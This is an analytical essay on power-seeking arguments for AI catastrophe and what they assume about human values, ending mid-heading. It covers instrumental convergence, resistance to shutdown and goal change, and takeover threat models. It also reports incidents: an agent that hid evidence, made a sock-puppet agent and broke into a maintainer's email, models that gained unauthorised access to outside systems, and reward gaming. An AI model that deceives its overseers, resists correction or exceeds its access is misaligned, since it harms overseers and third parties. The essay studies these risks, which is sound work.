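# Power-seeking arguments for AI risk and what they assume about human values

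## Two ways to argue that AI could be catastrophic

Power-seeking arguments are arguments in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Their proponents claim that a sufficiently capable AI system would try to gain power its makers never meant it to have, and that humanity could permanently lose its own power as a result. Power here means whatever is useful to agents with many different goals, such as money, computing resources, influence and continued existence. Power-seeking is any active effort to gain or keep it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review article in *Philosophy Compass*, treat the "Problem of Power-Seeking" as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI.

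An older argument for a similar conclusion starts from the complexity of human values. According to this argument, human values are a small target, and a powerful AI system that misses them even slightly will produce a future worth almost nothing. The power-seeking argument starts instead from a system whose objectives differ from what its makers intended, and from the power such a system would take from people. It can therefore seem to need no theory of what people value, which would be a considerable advantage because human values may not be consistent enough to serve as a target at all.

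### Goals, utility and intelligence

Both arguments use terms from decision theory. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. For someone who saves money to travel, money is an instrumental goal and travel is a final goal, or closer to one. Saying that an AI system has a goal in this sense describes how it selects actions and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

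Expected utility makes the idea exact. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. An action *a* may lead to any of several outcomes *o*, each with some probability, and its expected utility is the sum of the utilities weighted by those probabilities:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest sum. The formula allows *u* to assign any value to any outcome. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it were maximising some such function whenever its preferences meet a few conditions. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The remaining conditions concern gambles.

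In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) combined this picture with two claims about artificial agents. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A very intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating digits of pi. Bostrom argued that this could be so even if there are moral truths that would motivate any fully rational agent, because a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever further faculty it takes to grasp them.

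The thesis is about which agents are possible, and it leaves open which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom also claimed that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That claim is empirical, and he made it before developers had systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing, so it needs separate support today.

Bostrom's other claim was the instrumental convergence thesis, that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, suppose the sand-counting system has a 50% chance of finishing if it starts at once, and a 90% chance if it first makes sure that nobody can switch it off. If a finished count has a utility of 1 and an unfinished one has a utility of 0, the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.9, so the system does better by securing itself first.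 The same is true if the goal is to calculate digits of pi or cure a disease, as long as the probabilities are the same.

Self-preservation was one of Bostrom's examples. Another was what he called goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to resist changes to them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. Convergence is a tendency across many goals and situations, and a particular agent may have no reason to preserve itself or its goals.

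### The value-fragility argument

The best-known short statement of the older argument is *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It claims that any future not shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one superb experience and replay it forever. A second mind has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels the thrill of discovery without discovering anything. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this is possible.

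The argument in these examples needs two separate ideas. The first is that optimisation can turn a small omission in a system's goal into the complete loss of a good. Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources among several goods, and its utility function counts all but one of them. Each unit spent on the missing good is a unit not spent on the others, so the plan that scores highest gives the missing good nothing. The second idea is that the value of a future is not simply the sum of the goods in it. If it were, a future that lacked one of ten goods might still be nine-tenths as valuable. Yudkowsky held that there is more than one dimension of value whose loss alone would make the whole future worthless, though he did not say this of every dimension.

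Many readers find this parochial and ask why a galaxy full of minds unlike ours, absorbed in their own projects, should count as worthless. Yudkowsky spent much of the essay on this objection. He replied that he would welcome such a galaxy, but that a liking for variety, sentience and discovery is itself a human value, which most possible minds would not share. He also rejected the idea that any successful mind would develop boredom because boredom is useful. An efficient maximiser, he argued, would explore its options for a while, settle on the best one it had found, and repeat it.

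Yudkowsky wrote that the essay gives only the conclusion of his argument, and that the full case rests on about three-quarters of his earlier posts. He also wrote that any criterion for calling a change an improvement is physically present in human brains and nowhere else. The argument therefore presupposes that human brains contain such a criterion, however detailed it may be.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the worry more fully by combining orthogonality and instrumental convergence with the claim that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Such a system could have goals unlike any human's and good reason to acquire resources without limit. People would be an obstacle, because their bodies and the resources they need to live are made of matter the system could use. The book contains much of the later power-seeking argument and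 also discusses the problem of how to give a machine the right values.

### How the emphasis changed between 2018 and 2021

Paul Christiano, who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers) at OpenAI, defined the problem more narrowly. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do, a property now known as intent alignment. He treated working out which thing is right as a separate problem. In a postscript, he recalled that he had earlier used "the alignment problem" to mean the task of building AI systems that share human preferences or values, which is a different standard for an AI to meet.

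A year later, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described in two parts what might happen if nobody solved the narrower problem. In the first, society gets better and better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported safety, and people gradually lose the ability to steer by anything else. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and performing well is a good way for such a system to gain influence. Good scores therefore cannot distinguish it from a system that pursues the intended goal. Christiano thought this "very plausible" as a default outcome. He also saw some reason for hope, because training adjusts systems gradually and might find ones that behave roughly as intended before any are sophisticated enough to perform well just to gain influence.

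Christiano's account keeps the small target from Yudkowsky's older argument, but the target a system is likely to miss is now its makers' intention instead of the whole of human value. Christiano expected influence-seeking because a wide variety of goals would lead to it, while the intended goal is narrower.

Commentators noticed that the arguments for AI risk were changing, but not all of them meant the move from values to power. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, focused mainly on the premise that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. He argued that *Superintelligence* relied on such a jump to show that one system could gain a decisive advantage and that people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error. Christiano and the AI researcher Katja Grace had dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. Other writers had moved to misuse, war between great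 powers, or competition that erodes values. Adamczewski complained that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones. His essay is good evidence that the arguments had diversified, but weak evidence that they had moved from values to power, because the harm he found in Christiano and Grace was still that human values would "eventually fade from prominence".

In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) made control central to what he called the second species argument. People control the world more than any other species does because of their intelligence. If they build autonomous agents that are much more intelligent than they are, that pursue large-scale goals, and whose goals conflict with human ones, those agents could gain control of humanity's future. Yet Ngo described what humanity would lose as the ability to create a "valuable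 and worthwhile future".

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the case as six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021). The last premise is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Carlsmith focused on power-seeking, rather than the other ways AI systems can go wrong, because systems that don't seek power are easier to contain. They can do a lot of harm, but only with the power they already have, and they will not try to keep that power when people intervene.

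Carlsmith disagreed with the suggestion that the arguments had drifted. For him and others he knew, the "basic thrust" had been fairly constant: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were problematic they might have incentives to disempower humans. Bostrom's 2012 paper supports him on the incentives, and Yudkowsky now relies on them too. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, compares an AI's instrumental goals to a driver's need for fuel, which hardly depends on the destination, and argues that an AI could be dangerous through indifference to people, without malice. The role of human values in the arguments did change. Carlsmith called behaviour misaligned when designers did not intend it and it arose from problems with the system's objectives. He could state this definition without describing a good future.

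### Prediction and verdict

Christiano recently stated the newer framing plainly. On 9 November 2026 he gave "AI alignment: What's working and what's not", the first of three Hinton Lectures, in Toronto (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*). *Driverless*, by the journalist Paul Wells (2026), reports that he opened by saying the world faced "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the coming three years. By a takeover Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue goals and be in charge on Earth, as humans are now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development continued as fast as possible, he said, the chance was "something like a coin flip". A week later, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

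Christiano's main illustration in Toronto was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To get past a human maintainer, it hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, warned at the same event that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. The agent's behaviour fits that warning and is a striking example of instrumental behaviour, but it falls well short of a lasting bid for power, since the agent's aim was to complete one task.

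The definition of a takeover contains no judgement of good or bad, so an observer could check whether one had happened without knowing what humans value. Christiano then went on, as Wells recorded, to call a takeover a terrible situation. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that even if nobody did, a takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". The definition and the probabilities make up a prediction about what AI systems will do and who will be in control afterwards. Calling that outcome "terrible" is a separate part of the argument, a verdict that needs an evaluative standard for judging one outcome better or worse than another.

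Yudkowsky's essay predicted a future without worth, so its prediction could not be separated from the verdict that such a future would be bad. In the newer power-seeking argument, the prediction and the verdict can be separated. The verdict hardly seems to need defending in everyday discussion, but it is open to question once someone doubts that human values form a standard at all.

### Degrees of value incoherence

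A person's or group's values are incoherent when their preferences do not fit one consistent ranking. This incoherence comes in degrees, and its milder forms are familiar.

Gaps are the mildest defect in preferences. Suppose a woman must choose between careers as a lawyer and a musician and cannot rank them. Adding a thousand dollars to the lawyer's salary doesn't settle her choice, as it would if she were indifferent. Her preferences violate completeness, but they don't contradict each other. Several complete rankings agree with all the preferences she does have, and each is called a completion of her preferences.

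Other preferences reverse when the same options are described differently. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone; 72% chose the first. A second group saw the same options described in terms of deaths. Only 22% chose the first programme when told that 400 people would certainly die under it. Completing these preferences means overruling some of what people choose, and somebody has to decide which description brings out the preference that counts.

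With a cycle, the preferences themselves conflict. For example, someone might prefer flat A to flat B for its lower rent, B to C for its quieter street, and C to A for its extra room. No utility function can represent these preferences, since it would have to satisfy *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A). Such a person might start with C, pay a little to swap it for B, pay again to swap B for A, and pay again to swap A for C, ending up with the same flat and less money.

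When people disagree, majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so "what humanity wants" has no obvious meaning even for this small group.

The radical view goes further and holds that no fact settles what anyone values. A man might say that he values his health and still smoke every day. Perhaps he values health most and is weak-willed, or perhaps he values smoking more and says what others expect of him. On milder views, one of these readings is correct, and more evidence or more reflection on his part could reveal it. On the radical view, no fact makes either reading correct, and no amount of correction or reflection would produce a single ranking of his values. Any way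 of completing that ranking would be invented, and no more his than the alternatives.

A person can find two options hard to rank without having incoherent preferences. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and they are still comparable. Mozart and Michelangelo might be on a par in creativity. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly more creative Mozart would still not be clearly more creative than Michelangelo, so they are not equal either. But both are plainly more creative than a talentless sculptor, and Chang thinks it implausible that a series of small improvements to the sculptor could at some point make him impossible to compare with Mozart. If Chang is right, the woman choosing between two careers may have coherent preferences, because her difficulty may come from a relation between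 the careers rather than a flaw in her preferences. A person can also regard two good futures as on a par while being quite certain that both are better than a third.

If human values are radically incoherent, the value-fragility argument is directly threatened, because there is no definite set of values for an AI to narrowly miss. The prediction in the power-seeking argument seems safer, since the sand-counting system gains by securing itself whether or not the people around it have consistent preferences. But the argument may still need human values to conclude that the outcome would be bad, and it is an open question how coherent those values must be. People would need highly consistent preferences to rank every possible future, but they might need very little consistency to judge that it is worse for everyone to die than to live.

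## Carlsmith's six-premise argument and where humans appear in it

A short summary of the power-seeking argument can hide where it depends on what people want or value. Carlsmith's version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is easier to examine because he defined most of the terms in his six premises and gave each premise a probability. He later cut the work to less than half its length for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticised the argument in this form and named the premises Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe.

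### The systems the argument is about

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He called them APS systems.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. These tasks include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This is a less demanding standard than superintelligence, or even the ability to do everything a person can do. A system that was superb at hacking but mediocre at everything else could meet it, and so could a set of smaller programs working together.

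Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also counts because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. A thermostat doesn't count, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to promote some objective of its own.

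Strategic awareness depends on how much of the world a system's model covers. A strategically aware system can work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks this awareness because its model covers only the Go board. The agent in Christiano's Toronto lecture, which invented an ordinary user to win over a human maintainer, seems to have had at least some of it.

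Carlsmith avoided models of utility maximisation, so his argument doesn't use the expected-utility formula or the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on preferences. The objectives of an APS system needn't be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances, and the system needn't plan all the time. It only has to resemble a planner closely enough that people can predict its behaviour by asking what would serve its objectives. An AI system with gaps or conflicts in its preferences could still be dangerous in the way he described, just as people with such preferences still plan trips and start companies.

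### Misaligned behaviour and the electrical grid

An AI system can disappoint its designers without being misaligned. Suppose they build one to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it wrongly expects a share price to rise. The system was trying to do what they wanted but lacked the skill. Misaligned behaviour, in Carlsmith's sense, comes from a system's objectives and is usually competent. He compared a failure of skill to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company.

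Carlsmith called a system fully aligned if it wouldn't behave in a misaligned way on any physically possible input. He argued that even this standard doesn't require the system to share its designer's values. Bostrom had said in a 2015 talk that he saw no way to keep a superintelligence safe except by making it share our values. Carlsmith found that a strange condition to place on a house-cleaning robot or a financial manager, neither of which needs to know its owner's views on politics or romantic partners. A fully aligned system might shut down or ask for guidance when it received an input its designers hadn't meant it to handle.

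One of his examples involves no human values. Bob wants only to maximise paperclips, and he builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even if his efforts go wrong and kill Bob.

Much misaligned behaviour would pose no threat to humanity as a whole. Carlsmith described an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives causes it to send electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B could be seriously harmed. But the system hasn't hacked into extra computers to find better ways of supplying town A or resisted the engineers who want to take away its control of the grid, so they can correct the problem once they notice it.

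Hacking and resistance of that kind would be misaligned power-seeking, which Carlsmith singled out because the system would be working against people's attempts to correct it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable agent that sought power would also try to spread and look for ways around the people containing it.

### Why a misaligned system would seek power

Carlsmith used his own version of instrumental convergence to argue that not every misaligned system would be like the simple grid controller. He considered an APS system that is less than fully aligned and whose misaligned behaviour includes strategically aware planning in pursuit of problematic objectives. He claimed that, "in general and by default", we should expect such a system to seek power in misaligned ways on at least some inputs.

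Carlsmith's claim covers only systems whose objectives are already problematic, whereas Bostrom's thesis covered a wide range of final goals, objectionable or not. Carlsmith acknowledged that systems with good objectives also have reasons to gain some kinds of power, but their objectives can rule out unacceptable ways of gaining it. For example, a well-designed hospital AI might ask for more computers but wouldn't steal them.

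Carlsmith described instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, not a conceptual one. Power helps with most objectives almost by definition, but that doesn't mean a trained system will act on this fact. One piece of evidence was an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but neither team earned rewards for handling the objects. The hiders still learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out of their room. The seekers then learned to get in using a ramp, and the hiders learned to seize the ramp first.

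The experiment is a clear case of agents taking control of resources because the resources were useful. But the simulated world was very simple, and Carlsmith wasn't sure how much the agents were planning. The researchers also didn't discourage this behaviour, whereas developers of advanced AI would presumably penalise any dangerous power-seeking they noticed.

Such penalties might produce exceptions to the rule. A more sophisticated grid controller might plan cleverly to supply only town A and understand how power is useful, yet never consider a plan to gain it. Carlsmith thought it would be great news if such systems were easy to train. He doubted they would be, because the system would have to keep ignoring a useful fact it could infer from its own model of the world. He also said this part of the argument was one of the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead.

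#### The objection that people aren't very power-hungry

People plan strategically too, and most of them show little interest in conquest. The psychologist Steven Pinker joked in 2018 that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence without that defect. Carlsmith replied that power-seeking depends on an agent's capabilities and circumstances as well as its objectives. Most people are about as capable as their peers, face laws and social pressure, and think many ways of gaining power are wrong. Few would find it worthwhile to devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque. If an AI system could gain power that easily, we should expect it to do so.

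But picking up the cheque harms nobody. Thorstad instead used the example of robbing a bank. He has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument needs AI systems that would pursue power to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad thinks the usefulness of power doesn't establish that they would go that far. Carlsmith had already listed ethical constraints among the things that hold people back, so they mainly disagree about whether AI systems would have similar scruples.

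Another objection is that evolution made people ambitious and that AI systems won't share this history. Carlsmith answered that he had started from the usefulness of power, which doesn't depend on where an agent came from, and hadn't inferred AI behavior from human behavior. He took more seriously the possibility that developers could train power-seeking out of their systems, since evolution never selected against it in people.

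### The six premises and their probabilities

Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true. The percentages are Carlsmith's credences from 2021, meaning his degrees of confidence expressed as probabilities. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
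4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and together they will cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Because each credence is conditional on the earlier premises, multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true:

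0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%. He gave the premise about alignment difficulty a probability of only 40%, although he expected full alignment to be very hard. One source of difficulty is that designers often train a system on a proxy, something that usually accompanies what they want but can also occur without it. For example, one AI system earned rewards for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, and it learned to circle the same blocks instead of racing.

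Training can also go wrong when the rewards are right. Bales and colleagues described a system that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It also learned to collect shields for protection and kept collecting them in places without monsters, where they were useless. Carlsmith stressed that a system may fully understand what its designers want and still pursue something else.

He doubted whether these difficulties would persist in practice. A system needs to behave well only on the inputs it actually receives, and developers can limit its abilities, monitor it closely and choose where to use it. They also have a strong incentive not to sell a product that visibly misbehaves. As a counterargument, Carlsmith imagined scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees design vaccines and win elections for clients in return for food and entertainment,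 but they don't care about being helpful. If they could provide a vaccine during a pandemic, someone would probably give them influence over the world despite the danger.

The premise about a trillion dollars of damage could fail if earlier, smaller incidents frightened people into acting. Even if it held, humanity might still recover. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina by Carlsmith's figures, and he thought a disaster of that size was very different from the loss of all human power.

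The result is sensitive to these judgements. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In a May 2022 note, he raised the total to more than 10% without giving new credences for the individual premises. But someone who treats the first two premises as certain and keeps his original numbers for the rest gets almost 10%.

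Carlsmith's credences in the first five premises multiply to about 5.4%, his implied probability of permanent disempowerment by this route. The final premise, that this disempowerment would be catastrophic, lowers the figure only to 5.1%. Nearly all of his expressed doubt is therefore about whether disempowerment will happen, and he wrote that he hadn't thought very much about the final premise.

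### Where people appear in the premises

For each premise, the table lists the words that refer to people and what someone would need to know about people to judge whether the premise is true. The premise names are Thorstad's.

| Premise | Words that refer to people | What one needs to know about people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | "best humans", "power over humans" (in the definition of APS systems) | How well they perform certain tasks, and what gives someone power over them |
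| 2. Incentives | "incentives" | What companies, governments and customers will pay for or compete over |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | "unintended", "attractive to deploy" | What designers intend, and what would tempt someone to deploy a system |
| 4. Power-Seeking | "unintended", "damage" | What designers intend, and the cost of the harm in money |
| 5. Disempowerment | "disempowering", "humanity" | What power people have, and whether they could recover it after losing it |
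| 6. Catastrophe | "existential catastrophe" | Which futures are better or worse, which requires an evaluative standard |

People's wants matter to the premise about incentives only because they affect what people do. In Carlsmith's example, if people will pay for tables and the cheapest way to make them uses flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. In the same way, demand for useful AI could lead companies to build APS systems that nobody especially wanted. The buyers' preferences needn't be consistent, since a manager whose choices reverse when someone describes the options differently can still buy AI.

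Carlsmith began to judge AI behaviour against people's intentions when he introduced the premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking, in which he used the word "unintended". When he later assigned credences to these premises, he wrote "misaligned" instead, but this makes little difference here because he defined misaligned behaviour as a kind of unintended behaviour. He left "intended" vague, and assumed that designers generally don't intend their systems to lie, steal, harm people or resist being shut down through the proper channels.

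The word also limits which disasters count. If a general orders an AI system to seize control of a country and the system obeys, the result may be terrible, but the power-seeking was intended. Carlsmith's estimate excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

He briefly considered dropping alignment and referring only to catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source. That would remove the reference to intentions, but the third premise, rather than the sixth, would then introduce a judgement about which outcomes are bad. Other definitions of misalignment have a similar effect. Thorstad quotes one by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, on which goals are misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". Bales and colleagues, however, wrote of behaviour contrary to designers' intentions, as Carlsmith did.

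Thorstad discussed misalignment in terms of desirable goals and pointed out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. No one would expect a takeover from such a small failure. He suggested that the argument needs something stronger, such as a system that gives human disempowerment far less negative weight than is desirable. This stronger definition repairs the argument, but it already assumes that disempowerment is bad and that there is a fact about roughly how bad an AI should consider it.

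The trillion-dollar threshold depends less on human interests. Carlsmith used it to make "high-impact" more precise, and compared it with the costs of the Chernobyl disaster (about $770 billion) and of Covid-19 in the United States (an estimated $16 trillion). Such figures depend partly on the prices people pay and on what they would pay to avoid harm, but they don't require a ranking of every possible future. The threshold also isn't essential, since the summary at the start of Carlsmith's report refers only to power-seeking "in high-impact ways".

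"Disempowering" is a less plain description of who holds power than it looks, because people can lose power in several senses and some losses are worse than others. Bales observed in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from people losing democratic control of it.

The sixth premise is the only one that can't be stated without an evaluative standard. Carlsmith loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Someone who thinks no fact makes one future more valuable than another could accept the first five premises, along with a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment, and still reject the sixth.

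### Dung's argument

Thorstad also cites a related argument published by the philosopher Leonard Dung in 2024. It has five premises about the period up to 2100: humanity will become able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it, someone will build such AI, some of that AI will be misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and this AI will succeed.

The last step is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that people will be able to build such a powerful AI. Dung assigned no probabilities to the premises and invited readers to supply their own. The probability that all five premises are true is a lower bound on the probability of disempowerment, which could also happen in other ways.

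Dung refers to people in terms close to Carlsmith's. Dung calls an AI misaligned if it isn't trying to do what its designers want. Humanity is permanently disempowered, in Dung's sense, if it can never again determine its own future, whether because everyone is dead or because AI systems control people's lives as people now control the lives of chimpanzees. Dung also writes of humanity "trying" to build AI, but explains this as companies, states and other actors putting enough effort into building it and too little into stopping it. This explanation doesn't require humanity to have a single set of preferences.

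Dung's argument has no premise about catastrophe and ends with the prediction that humanity will lose its power. Dung evaluates that outcome afterwards, in remarks about the roughly eight billion people who would die or suffer some other very serious harm, and about the people who might otherwise have lived flourishing lives in the future. Rejecting those remarks would give a reader no reason to reject the argument.

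One reason Dung gave for expecting misalignment is that human goals are complex, diverse and possibly inconsistent, so any explicit list of what people care about would leave out something important, which the AI would then neglect. On this view, incoherent values would make disempowerment more likely because designers would find it harder to give an AI the right goals. Carlsmith warned against treating alignment as mainly a matter of writing down everything we value, since future training methods might not need such a list. The difficulty is also serious only for some aims. It matters much less if designers want an AI that supplies electricity to two towns and lets the engineers switch it off than if they want one that respects everything people care about.

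## Whether designers' intentions are an easier standard than human values

Carlsmith could state most of his premises without asking what makes a future good, because he measured AI behaviour against what its designers intend. This is an advantage only if intentions are easier to determine than values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished several things an AI might follow, including people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can easily differ. A man who tells a driverless taxi to reach the airport as fast as possible presumably intends it to obey the speed limit. If he is angrily leaving a good job, it may be in his interest to miss the flight.

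### Acting on a hypothesis about what someone wants

Christiano calls an AI intent-aligned if it is trying to do what a person wants it to do. This definition has two readings. On one, the AI must want the particular things the person wants, so if she wants oranges, it must be trying to get oranges. On the other, which Christiano meant and which philosophers call *de dicto*, the AI must be trying to get whatever she wants, so it has to form a hypothesis about her wishes and act on it. In Christiano's example, an AI that goes out to buy apples because it believes its owner likes them is still aligned, even though she prefers oranges.

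Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants apples and a 30% chance that she wants oranges. The right fruit is worth 1 to her and the wrong fruit is worth nothing. Buying apples without asking has an expected value of 0.7. Asking first guarantees the right fruit, but the interruption reduces the value by some amount *c*, to 1 − *c*, so the AI should ask whenever *c* is below 0.3. The AI can work this out without having any preference between the fruits itself. Christiano expected an aligned AI to make this kind of judgement, taking into account how important the choice is, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be.

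An AI that shares a person's goals can behave like an intent-aligned AI, but for a different reason. In Carlsmith's example, Fred is a paperclip maximiser who wants exactly what his maker, Bob, wants. If Bob lost interest in paperclips, Fred would keep making them, whereas an intent-aligned Fred would try to find out what Bob wanted instead.

Intent alignment can also require much less knowledge than sharing values. Carlsmith's house-cleaning robot doesn't need to know its owner's politics. If it can't tell whether a stack of old campaign leaflets is rubbish or a treasured collection, it can ask the owner.

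Christiano admitted that "what H wants", where H is the person, is an even more problematic phrase than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. Writers can also easily slide from what one person wants to what everyone wants. In a podcast interview (AXRP, 2021), Christiano spoke of an AI that tries to do what "we" want, and his example of misalignment was an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. An AI can form a sensible hypothesis about one woman's shopping, but forming one about what humanity wants is much harder, since a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

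### What counts as intended

Carlsmith's standard concerns designers' intentions, and in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he noted several cases in which "intended" is unclear. Designers can intend an action without foreseeing it. Nobody at DeepMind could predict each move AlphaGo would make, but its designers still intended its strong play at a more general level.

The opposite case, in which designers think it likely that a system will seek power in ways they don't want but deploy it anyway, is harder. Carlsmith counted the resulting power-seeking as unintended, though he admitted that this choice "isn't particularly principled". The choice matters because some developers warn publicly about the dangers of the systems they release. If foreseeing a disaster made it intended, his argument would exclude some of the disasters that worry people most. Ordinary usage supports him. A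 driver who speeds to work knowing that he might hit someone doesn't intend to hit anyone, however much we blame him.

Designers may also have no intentions about some situations. If they never thought about asteroids, there may be no answer to whether they intended a robot to react in a particular way to an asteroid impact. Carlsmith suggested that "would be unwanted" might work better in such cases. That phrase replaces what designers had in mind with what they would want if they considered the matter. The answer is sometimes obvious, since hardly any designer would want the robot to lock people inside a burning building. But someone whose choices depend on how the options are described might give different answers to different versions of the question. The difficulty is greatest for full alignment, which covers every physically possible input, and smaller for what Carlsmith called practical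 alignment, which covers only the inputs a system will actually receive.

Evaluators have already met this problem in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The evaluators had planned only for attacks on simulated targets. Even so, it is easy to say that they would not have wanted the models to break into strangers' computers. It is harder to say whether the models were misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, because their behaviour may be partly due to the false information they received rather than to their objectives.

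Objectives and beliefs can be hard to separate even in a simple case. Carlsmith gives the example of a stock-market AI that loses money because it wrongly expects a share price to rise. Christiano pointed out that, given this false belief, its owner would do better if the AI were trying to lose money, so in one sense it is trying to do something its owner doesn't want. Carlsmith replied that whether the AI counts as aligned probably depends on a common-sense reading of the combined objectives and abilities its designers had in mind.

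He kept "unintended" despite these problems because he thought the alternatives were worse. "Unwanted" would be too broad because it would cover every lack of skill, since he might want a game-playing program to play better or an AI to help him find love. "Catastrophic" would include disasters that have nothing to do with power-seeking. It would also leave out attempts to gain power that do little harm individually, especially before a system's release or when no single AI is dominant.

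### The same minds have both

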